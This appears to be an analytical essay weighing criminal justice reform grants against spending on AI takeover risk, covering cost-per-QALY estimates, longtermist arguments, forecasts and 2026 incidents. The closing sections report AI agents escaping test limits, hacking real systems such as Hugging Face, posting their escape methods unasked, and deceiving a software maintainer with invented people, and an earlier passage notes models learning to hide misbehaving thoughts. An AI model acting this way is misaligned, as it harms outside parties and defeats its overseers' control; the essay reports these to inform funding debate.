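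The model also omits harm to prisoners' families, the work that freed people might do, and the risk of a political backlash against reform. Sempere thought its worst omissions were the public money that reform would save on prisons and the crimes that freed people might commit. He added both in an appendix he called extremely rough. His inputs imply that each year of imprisonment avoided saves the public about $35,000 and costs crime victims about $7,000.

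The appendix probably understates the harm to victims. Sempere assumed that a person who reoffends commits between one and ten crimes before being caught again, but he counted only one. Including the rest would raise the cost to victims to about $27,000, which would nearly cancel the savings but leave most of the benefit to prisoners.

It is also unclear how much crime would rise. A review that the foundation commissioned found no strong evidence that modest cuts in imprisonment would harm society, because additional crimes after release roughly offset those prevented while people are locked up. Sempere gave this finding little weight for systemic reform, since the underlying studies follow small changes over a short time. Much lighter sentences across the country might make crime more attractive in the long run.

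### Was the exit too slow?

Sempere also complained that about $100 million, half of the total, went to criminal justice after the foundation concluded in 2019 that global health was a better use of money. He described a jump in grants that year and the $50 million for Just Impact in 2021 as two golden parachutes.

Open Philanthropy replied that the 2019 jump came from its record-keeping. It publishes the full value of a multi-year grant in the first year, so three annual payments of $3 million appear as one $9 million grant. Its actual budget for the programme stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. Sempere answered that earlier grants had committed less money in advance, which the foundation's explanation did not account for.

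The reply addresses the supposed jump in spending but not the complaint about delay. Two and a half years at $25 million a year comes to about $63 million, and the Just Impact grant brings the total above $110 million. The foundation gave other reasons for leaving gradually. It said some grantees had refused larger grants because they feared the foundation would change its priorities and they would have to dismiss staff. A sudden exit, it argued, would have confirmed that fear and made it harder to recruit programme officers for other causes. The foundation also said that Cockburn had taught it a lot about funding advocacy, including how much an organisation's leadership matters.

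Another defence was that Just Impact could attract money from other donors. Five of them committed $39 million at the start, including $30 million from one anonymous donor. If that money would otherwise have done no good, and the programme returned 250 times its cost, the foundation's $50 million would have had an effective return of about 445 times. To reach 1,000 times, Just Impact would have had to attract $150 million from other donors. A commenter on the foundation's reply objected that those donors might otherwise have supported useful work abroad, such as crime prevention.

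### Should QALYs decide the value of a movement?

Another objection is that Sempere used the wrong measure. Grants to a movement pay for leaders, organisations and changes in public opinion that may make later reforms much cheaper, and an estimate of prison years averted will miss most of this. For example, the John M. Olin Foundation spent about $370 million over half a century and helped build the conservative legal movement in the United States. Counting only the laws that its grants changed directly would miss much of its influence.

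But the Olin Foundation is not a typical case, because movements that fail attract less attention than those that succeed. A funder can also look for earlier signs of progress, such as wider public support, allies in both parties and reforms that survive the next election. By these standards, the criminal justice record is mixed. The criminal justice programme funded groups working to elect or influence reform-minded prosecutors. In June 2022 voters in San Francisco recalled one such prosecutor, Chesa Boudin, after his opponents blamed him for crime. Some sympathetic critics think the programme should have spent more on drug treatment, supervision after release and other work that would make the public feel safe.

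The Pew Charitable Trusts sought out conservatives and state legislators instead. In 2007 Texas put about $240 million into treatment and other alternatives to prison, and Pew paid advocates to promote its example in other states. Open Philanthropy gave Pew's project $3 million but put much more into groups led by people with direct experience of prison.

Anyone who rejects QALYs as a measure of movement building also has to reject them for takeover research, because much of the money for that research trains researchers and builds a field, and its benefits may appear years later or never. Dropping QALYs would remove an unfavourable comparison between justice reform and malaria nets, but it would not show that reform deserves money ahead of AI safety.

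Some on the left object to billionaires directing reform at all. Truthout's *Billionaire-Funded Criminal Justice Reform Actually Expands Carceral System* criticises Arnold Ventures, the organisation through which the former energy trader John Arnold and his wife Laura fund research and advocacy. Arnold's foundation developed and promoted a risk score to help decide who is released before trial. Truthout argues that such tools rely on records shaped by racist policing and make the system look fair while leaving its power intact. It also objects that wealthy donors shape policy without answering to the public.

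Open Philanthropy supported campaigns to end cash bail and many groups led by former prisoners, so the complaint about risk scores applies to it less well than the complaint about accountability. Cockburn could make some grants on her own judgement, and the groups the foundation had helped to build had no vote when it decided in 2019 that malaria nets were more cost-effective. Moving AI safety money to justice groups would leave the same few donors free to withdraw it later.

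### Just Impact after 2021

Cockburn and her colleague Jesse Rothman took the programme's work to Just Impact, which makes grants and advises other donors. Open Philanthropy's launch grant was meant to last three and a half years, until about May 2025. In May 2024, the foundation updated the published amount to $52 million, almost the same as the original figure. Just Impact promised to put a fifth of its grants into efforts led by former prisoners and others directly affected by the system.

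Its political arm, the Accountable Justice Action Fund, can lobby and support candidates. Contributions to the fund fell from $19.9 million in the year ending August 2022 to $11.5 million the next year and $2.1 million the year after, according to ProPublica's *Accountable Justice Action Fund*.

Open Philanthropy kept giving during this period. Grantable's *Accountable Justice Action Fund*, which compiles tax filings, lists $11.5 million from the foundation's own political arm in 2023, nearly equal to the total contributions the action fund reported for the year to August 2023. It lists another $6.4 million for 2024, some of which probably arrived after August. Other donors scarcely appear in these accounts. They may have given instead to a separate charitable fund that pools money from several donors, described in Giving Compass' *The Just Impact Fund*.

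The Accountable Justice Action Fund gave about $5 million to 12 organisations in the year to August 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). The largest grant, $2.2 million, went to the Working Families Organization, and Color of Change received $750,000. Just Impact also recommended more than $5 million in grants through a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors suggest gifts to charities. These total a little over $10 million, less than half of the programme's old annual budget, though other funders committed more than $5 million on Just Impact's advice in 2023. The action fund had $18.5 million at the end of August 2024, enough for more than two and a half years at its current rate of spending.

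## Why do longtermist researchers put takeover risk first?

Open Philanthropy ended its justice programme because it fell short of the standard set by malaria nets, but did not hold its AI grants to that standard. Some longtermist philosophers have made the comparison for AI. They conclude that money spent on takeover risk does more good than malaria nets, because a takeover could ruin humanity's entire future and few people are working to prevent one. Other researchers argue for more spending on AI safety based mainly on the benefits to people alive today.

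### The size of the future

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, even a small cut in existential risk has enormous expected value. On his most cautious estimate of how many people could live in the future, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. He proposed a rule called maxipok, under which altruists maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

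Longtermist researchers' main moral premise is that what happens matters equally whenever it happens (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*). Much of the rest of their argument is arithmetic about how many people are still to come. If 10 billion people live in each century and humanity lasts another million years, which is within the usual range for a mammal species, there will be 100 trillion more people. The number is vastly larger if our descendants settle other planets, or if computers can be conscious.

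Most effects of a grant fade within decades, but a grant that makes a permanent condition less likely has a lasting effect. Extinction is one such condition. Takeover by a superintelligent AI system could be another, because the system could copy itself, watch for rivals and keep power for as long as civilisation existed.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses this reasoning to compare several ways of spending $100. Its benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. The table gives the number of lives saved, or the equivalent in value, under three assumptions about how many people will live in the future.

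| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI figures come from two guesses that Greaves and MacAskill consider cautious. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least one-hundredth of that risk. On these assumptions, $1 billion would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000.

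AI safety ranks first in every column, although it has the weakest evidence. Astronomers know roughly how many large asteroids they have yet to find and what the search would cost, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. With 100 trillion future people, AI safety is also the only one of the three kinds of catastrophe prevention that saves more lives per dollar than bednets. If both guesses were 0.001 per cent instead, $100 spent on AI safety would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination of guesses unreasonable, though they acknowledge that others disagree.

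*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave longtermists their best-known ranking of existential risks. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. The AI figure combines a 50 per cent chance that someone builds human-level AI in that time with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. Ord warned that the estimates were meant only "to show the right order of magnitude", in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

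The case for preventing takeover also depends less on a disputed philosophical claim than the case for preventing the other dangers. Many people doubt that it is bad for future people never to exist, since nobody would be worse off. But after a takeover, an AI system might spread across the galaxy and create huge numbers of conscious beings, whose lives could go well or badly. People who see no loss in an empty universe can still want those lives to go well.

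Defenders of the longtermist case acknowledge that it holds only under certain conditions. It fails if people discount future welfare at even a modest rate just because it is in the future. It also depends on the world spending little on long-term projects now. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on AI risk and spent less than $30 million a year on it. They were not sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney likewise note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) that the standard case covers a small set of risks, in a small set of choices, at the present margin.

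MacAskill now rejects Bostrom's maxipok rule. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and Guive Assadi argue that people can improve the long-term future in many ways besides preventing existential catastrophe. The rule would make sense if every likely future were either excellent or terrible, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls "Dichotomy". If many futures fall in between, longtermists have reason to care which laws and values survive, as well as whether humanity keeps control.

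### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually compare problems by asking how much good it would do to solve each one (scale), how much of the problem extra work would solve (tractability), and how neglected it is. To combine the three into an estimate of the good an extra dollar does, a donor multiplies the good from solving the whole problem by the share that a 1 per cent larger budget would solve, then divides by the cost of that 1 per cent.

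Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a takeover kills all eight billion people. Removing the danger would save an expected 80 million lives. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent larger AI safety budget would remove one ten-thousandth of the danger, saving an expected 8,000 lives. The budget is expected to be about $1.85 billion in 2026, so a 1 per cent increase would cost $18.5 million, or about $2,300 per life. With the 2025 budget of $566 million, the cost would have been about $700 per life. If the budget grew to $5 billion and nothing else changed, the cost would reach $6,250 per life, and bednets, at $4,000 per life, would save more lives per dollar.

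80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its current assessment, *Loss of control*, covers all three factors.

80,000 Hours cites very different estimates of the scale of the risk. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked researchers to review his report on power-seeking AI systems. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at anywhere from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent on average, while "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, put it at 0.38 per cent. 80,000 Hours thinks AI's rapid progress since then has probably raised the risk.

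It argues that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious effort, since passengers would want engineers working on a plane that had a 1 per cent chance of crashing. That is a good reason to spend something on takeover risk, but it doesn't settle how much, or whether the next dollar should go there when the field already has more than a billion dollars.

The case now rests partly on observed behavior. In a test, researchers told Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to get around the limits on its internet access and email a safety researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. A few months later, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment without being told to and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has seen no substantial evidence of AI systems pursuing open-ended,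 long-term goals of their own or systematically trying to undermine human control.

On neglectedness, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. It thinks a few thousand do now, though not all of them focus on takeover. It compares them with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The comparison supports the claim that the field is small, but the estimates also show that it has grown quickly.

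Tractability is the hardest factor to judge. Researchers are trying to understand how models work internally, to have one AI system expose another's errors, and to set traps such as fake passwords that trigger an alarm when a model uses them. Policy specialists are working on safety standards and on making companies liable for damage. Some of this work may backfire. OpenAI's researchers found that training a model not to think about misbehaving could teach it to hide those thoughts and misbehave anyway. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, most said getting AI systems to pursue the right goals was harder than other problems in AI, though 70 per cent wanted safety research to be given more priority.

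### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that a government that strictly followed the longtermist argument would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. Such a government would lose the next election, so Shulman and Thornley ask what American agencies would recommend if they applied their ordinary cost-benefit rules to catastrophes.

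They start with Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and add his 5 per cent estimate for a full-scale nuclear war, whether or not it ends humanity's prospects. Together these give at least a 17 per cent chance, over a century, of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

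Shulman and Thornley propose precautions that include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new germs, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. Together, they expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To show that this risk reduction is a modest assumption, they ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and consider whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

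The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

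The benefit exceeds the cost by nearly $250 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. That alone would justify the spending, so the argument does not depend on longtermism. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a benefit a century away is worth about a thousandth of its face value.

The result is weaker evidence about takeover than about catastrophes in general, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. Under the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000 over the decade. If Ord's estimate of AI risk is right, that reduction is only about 0.15 per cent of the decade's AI risk.

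Passing a government's cost-benefit test is also easier than being a charity's best option. On the cautious assumptions, each dollar spent on preventing catastrophes returns about $1.60 in benefits to Americans. With values that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, it returns over $20. Open Philanthropy roughly estimated a 250-fold return on its justice grants. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Shulman and Thornley leave out the 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States. But someone could accept their argument that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes and still think that a private donor's next dollar should go to justice reform.

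### The break-even point

Eight billion people with an average of 40 healthy years left have 320 billion QALYs ahead of them. We can use this total to calculate how much $1 billion spent on preventing AI takeover would have to lower the chance of everyone's death to gain as many QALYs as the same sum spent on something else.

At Sempere's estimate of $8,160 per QALY for systemic criminal justice reform, $1 billion buys about 123,000 QALYs. Dividing that by 320 billion gives about 3.8 in 10 million. The table shows the same calculation for his other estimates, and for a version of the systemic reform estimate that assumes a year in prison is half as good as a year outside.

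| Other use of $1 billion | Cost per QALY | QALYs gained | Matching cut in the chance of everyone's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic reform, prison year half as good | $30,500 | 33,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Systemic reform | $8,160 | 123,000 | 4 in 10 million |
| Rikers-type campaign | $837 | 1.2 million | 37 in 10 million |
| Malaria nets | $245 | 4.1 million | 128 in 10 million |

The malaria figure is about 1.3 in 100,000. The Rikers row is hypothetical because that campaign would cost at most $15 million, so no funder could spend $1 billion on it. Sempere's range for systemic reform is so wide that the matching cut could be from about 0.1 to 24 in 10 million.

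Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers takeover risk by 1 in 100,000. That is about 26 times the reduction takeover work needs to match systemic reform, but slightly less than it needs to match malaria nets. If their guess is right, a donor who cares only about people now alive should fund nets. The longtermist ranking then depends on counting future people, or on a more hopeful guess about what safety research can do.

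Shulman and Thornley's estimates are similar. On average, $1 billion spent on their full set of precautions cuts each person's risk of death by about 14 in 10 million under their cautious assumption, and by about 69 in 10 million under the one they prefer. The precautions beat systemic reform on both estimates and the Rikers campaign only on the higher one, but they don't beat malaria nets on either.

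The result also depends on how likely a takeover is. If the chance of a takeover that kills everyone is 1 per cent, $1 billion spent on preventing it does as much good as systemic reform if it removes 1/26,000 of the danger, and as much as malaria nets if it removes 1/780. If the chance is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' figure for extinction caused by AI, those shares rise to 1/9,900 and 1/300. If it is 0.00002 per cent, like the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, even removing the whole danger for $1 billion would do less good than systemic reform.

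A takeover might also kill few people. If it killed one person in a hundred and left everyone else unharmed, takeover work would need to lower the risk by about 4 in 100,000 to match systemic reform, a hundred times the cut in the table. Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 would no longer be enough. If a takeover killed nobody but made every remaining year of life a tenth worse, the required cut would be ten times the one in the table.

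If people lived just as well under AI rule, no QALYs would be lost. 80,000 Hours would still call the takeover an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost its say over the future. Someone could agree out of concern for future generations or because they value self-government for its own sake, but they couldn't justify that view by counting QALYs.

If the danger is 20 years away, people alive today will have about 20 healthy years left to lose by then instead of 40. The required cut in risk therefore doubles, unless the donor also counts children born in the meantime.

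Nobody has measured how much takeover risk a dollar removes. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a model deceive its users less often, but they cannot observe how that changes the chance of a takeover. The effect might be negative if Timnit Gebru is right that safety donors helped start the race between AI companies. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work as likely to do harm as good. That is reasonable, but it supports only an expected reduction in risk above zero, and the comparison with justice reform requires one above 4 in 10 million. The estimate for justice reform is also largely guesswork, though it starts from a known number of prisoners.

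### Worldview diversification

A donor who weighs moral outlooks by how likely she thinks each is to be right can end up giving everything to takeover research even if she doubts longtermism. Suppose she thinks longtermism has a 1 per cent chance of being right, but that if it is, a dollar for takeover research does a million times as much good as a dollar for anything else. On average, a dollar for takeover research still does about ten thousand times as much good.

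Open Philanthropy avoids this result through worldview diversification, a policy under which each outlook's share of the budget goes to whatever does the most good by that outlook's standards. With $100 million, the donor might put $50 million into work on the long-term future and $50 million into helping people now, so that she makes some good grants whichever outlook is right. Splitting the money also limits diminishing returns in any one field. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns diminished strongly or were clearly worse than it could get elsewhere.

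A funder that takes longtermism seriously can also support justice reform in this way. But a separate budget for people alive today doesn't guarantee justice groups a share of it, and Open Philanthropy's justice programme lost its share to global health. A funder that treated justice for people wronged by their own society as a separate worldview could give it, say, $20 million of the $100 million, and justice groups would not have to be more cost-effective than malaria nets to receive it. Peter Favaloro and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy have called it an open question whether to divide the global health and wellbeing portfolio into more worldviews.

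Sempere criticises the policy as "more of a peace pact between different cause areas", which discourages staff from comparing them. He wants funders to compare causes as best they can and move money until the last dollar in each does about the same good. Nobody has measured how much good that dollar does in takeover research. A funder who guessed high would move money towards AI safety, while one who guessed low would probably move it to malaria nets. On Sempere's own estimates, justice groups would do better under the existing policy, provided they had a share of their own.

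## Is takeover risk too speculative to fund ahead of known harms?

People who call takeover risk speculative may mean any of three separate things: that it is very unlikely, that nobody knows how likely it is, or that nobody can tell whether work to reduce it helps. Plane crashes are very unlikely, but insurers know the odds. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a major war in the next decade, yet governments prepare for one. A doctor can know how common a disease is without knowing whether a new drug cures it.

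Each complaint leads to a different objection to funding takeover work ahead of justice groups. If takeover is very unlikely, only an enormous benefit could justify the spending, and a donor may refuse to base her budget on remote chances of enormous benefits. If the probability is unknown, any cost-benefit comparison depends on a made-up number. If nobody can tell whether the work helps, even a large and certain danger is no reason to fund it.

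### Thorstad's three mistakes

The benefit of reducing existential risk may be much smaller than longtermists think. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) challenges longtermists' calculations and leaves aside the philosophical objections to longtermism.

He argues that many estimates confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over humanity's whole future. Bostrom's claim that cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives refers to the total risk. A grant made today mostly affects the risk this century, and humanity would still have to survive every later one. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay at about 2 in a million in each of ten million centuries. Toby Ord estimates the risk from AI alone at 10 per cent over the next hundred years.

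The table shows how later risk lowers the value of a one-off risk reduction now. It is based on Greaves and MacAskill's guess that spending $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and on the assumption that 10 billion people live in each century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries, counting this one | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10,000 | 1 billion | $1 |
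| 1% | 100 | 10 million | $100 |
| 20% | 5 | 500,000 | $2,000 |

Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so takeover work goes from 4,000 times as good as nets to twice as good. If Greaves and MacAskill's guess is also ten times too generous, the cost in the last row rises to $20,000 and nets are about five times as good. The case for takeover work is weaker for anyone who thinks humanity will always be in danger, because the more dangerous later centuries are, the less it is worth to prevent a catastrophe in this one.

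The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring background risk, the risk from dangers a project doesn't address. Suppose existential risk is 20 per cent per century and AI takeover accounts for half of it. Eliminating takeover risk for ever would still leave a 10 per cent risk per century from pandemics, wars and other dangers, so humanity's expected future would only double, from five centuries to ten.

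The third is neglecting population dynamics. Longtermist estimates often assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has, but birth rates have fallen below replacement level in more than half the world's countries. If the number of people born halved every century, starting from 10 billion, only about 20 billion more people would be born, even with no risk of extinction.

Defenders reply that these are disputed assumptions about the future, not mathematical mistakes. They seem to be right, but in saying so they concede that the vast numbers depend on those assumptions. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which defends the case for reducing these threats, starts from an estimate of 10⁵² future people.

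The most important assumption is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad makes an exception for it in his blog series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Even a small chance that the hypothesis is true can matter to a donor. If she gives it a 1 per cent chance, with later risk falling to 0.01 per cent a century, and otherwise expects risk of 20 per cent a century, the average expected future is about 105 centuries, and the cost per life drops back to about $95.

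So Thorstad's corrections don't defeat the longtermist case by themselves, but they show that it can depend on a hypothesis the donor thinks is 99 per cent likely to be false. They also don't change the break-even figure that counts only people now alive.

### Does takeover require a singularity?

People who expect the time of perils to end usually argue that a very capable and well-behaved AI system would help humanity manage its other dangers. This assumes that such a system is coming, which Thorstad also doubts. The singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that this hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported.

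The hypothesis has three steps. First, AI systems become able to improve their own intelligence. Second, each improvement makes the next one easier, so growth speeds up and continues for a long time. Third, this produces a system so far beyond human ability that it causes a sharp break in human history. Thorstad concentrates on the second step. He argues that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs much better evidence than a description of how self-improvement would feed on itself.

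He has several reasons to expect the loop to slow down. Researchers find the easy ideas first. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at its slowest step, such as an experiment that takes months however clever its designer is. Chips and electricity are limited. And intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it, as in chess, where multiplying a program's computing power by a given factor has tended to add a fixed number of points to its rating.

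Small differences in the assumed rate of growth can greatly change the outcome. If each generation of AI is 10 per cent better than the last, then after fifty improvements the system is 117 times as capable as the first. If the initial gain is 10 per cent but each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the hypothesis by assuming that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing its successor, but Thorstad replies that this assumption is the point in dispute.

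A defender can answer that AI might supply the extra researchers. Even if ideas are 18 times harder to find, progress could still speed up if a company can run a million copies of a capable AI researcher. The evidence so far is mixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. But when they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A single round of testing can't show how long this gap will last, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

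Takeover doesn't require a singularity. Thousands of AI agents with roughly human abilities, running quickly in systems that people had come to depend on, might be enough. Thorstad's argument weakens the case for a sudden takeover by one superintelligent system more than it weakens the case for a gradual loss of control. It does give people who expect a gradual loss of control more reason to expect warnings first.

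### Tiny chances and unforeseeable effects

Suppose a stranger promises a donor that he will save 10²⁴ people if she hands over her wallet. She thinks the chance that he can do it is one in 10²⁰. Giving him the wallet would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, so on a strict expected-value calculation she should do that instead of paying to free a hundred people from jail. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of vast value dominate every choice.

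It is surprisingly hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people to the certainty of saving fewer. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 people for certain, or ten times as many with a chance that is lower by one part in a thousand. Almost anyone would take the second option. But if she accepts the same trade about 14,000 times in a row, she ends up with a one-in-a-million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. She can prevent this only by refusing one of the trades, which means turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a trivial loss of probability.

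A donor could ignore all chances below some threshold, such as 1 in a million, but then her decision depends on how she groups her grants. A $1 billion programme that lowers takeover risk by 1 in 100,000 meets the threshold. If she divides it into a thousand grants of $1 million, each lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, and none of them meets it.

Greaves and MacAskill replied that the chances in their argument are too large for any sensible rule against fanaticism to exclude. This is a good reply in the case of takeover. People wear seat belts on trips where the chance of death is far below 1 in 100,000, and few call that fanatical. The charge does apply to a longtermist who would keep funding takeover research after concluding that it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of making any difference, on the grounds that 10²⁴ future people would still outweigh every prisoner alive.

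A separate difficulty, called cluelessness, is that nobody can predict the long-run effects of helping someone. Freeing a man from jail changes whom he meets and which children are born, and over centuries those effects could be far larger than the benefit to him. Often this doesn't matter, because the donor has no more reason to expect a tyrant among the man's descendants than a peacemaker, and the two possibilities roughly cancel.

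A grant's possible good and bad effects don't cancel out when there are specific reasons to expect each and no way to weigh them. Strict safety rules might slow reckless companies, or they might put companies in countries with weaker rules ahead. Longtermists reply that the effects of preventing a takeover are unusually foreseeable, because a takeover could be permanent. But that applies only to work that succeeds, so it doesn't help a donor who can't tell whether a particular grant makes takeover more or less likely.

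Justice groups are in a better position here because a donor who cares about someone in jail can see whether that person was released. A strict longtermist must also consider effects over the next million years, and those are no clearer for justice groups than for work on takeover risk.

### What do experts and forecasters expect?

In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was a 5 or 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The means were higher, at 14 to 19 per cent, because some people gave very high figures.

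The survey's 10 per cent median came from people whom Grace's team asked specifically about humans failing to control AI. Those asked about any way AI might cause the same outcome gave a median of 5 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one, so the wording alone can double an answer. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers who received the survey replied, and people with strong views may have been keener to reply.

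Superforecasters are usually much less worried, as their estimate of 0.38 per cent in the 2022 tournament showed. They earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and they have underestimated AI progress. In the same tournament they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Underestimating mathematical ability doesn't prove that superforecasters underestimate takeover risk, but it makes their low figure less reassuring.

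Experts have a different bias. People who think takeover is unlikely are less inclined to spend a career studying it, so specialists tend to be people who already found the arguments convincing. Company leaders have commercial reasons both to advertise their products' power and to play down the danger.

More discussion did little to bring the two sides together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, had a group of worried experts and a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, argue for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent among the worried and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

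A donor who has to combine those two figures could use either of two averages, and neither is obviously correct. The choice matters as much as the evidence. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent, and the sceptics' figure hardly affects it. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is about 1.5 per cent.

The objection that the probability is unknown is therefore strong, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. Even at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent, $1 billion spent on takeover work would match systemic justice reform, counting only people now alive, if it removed about 1/3,100 of the risk. The question is then whether the money could remove that much.

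### What AI agents did in 2026

All of those estimates predate the summer of 2026, as does the latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers for it. It found that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to escape human control for good, but were improving in relevant areas such as working independently.

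*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published an assessment titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said the breach, which happened in a real system rather than a laboratory, combined three things that researchers had long feared would occur together: an agent with the wrong goal, enough ability to act on it, and surroundings that let it do so.

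The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. That is a much lower bar than takeover, which would have to last. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

Anthropic found four cases of its Claude models entering real companies' systems during tests. In each case, Anthropic's partner had told the model it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. This is mildly reassuring, but the model probably had no route to the internet in most of those transcripts, so four in 481 million doesn't measure how often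 Claude would misbehave if it had the opportunity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a much higher rate in a test with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across several AI models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

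AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. It had also made some exercises look impossible to solve by permitted means. That may have pushed the agent towards breaking the rules, but the agent also broke them in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not be certain how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

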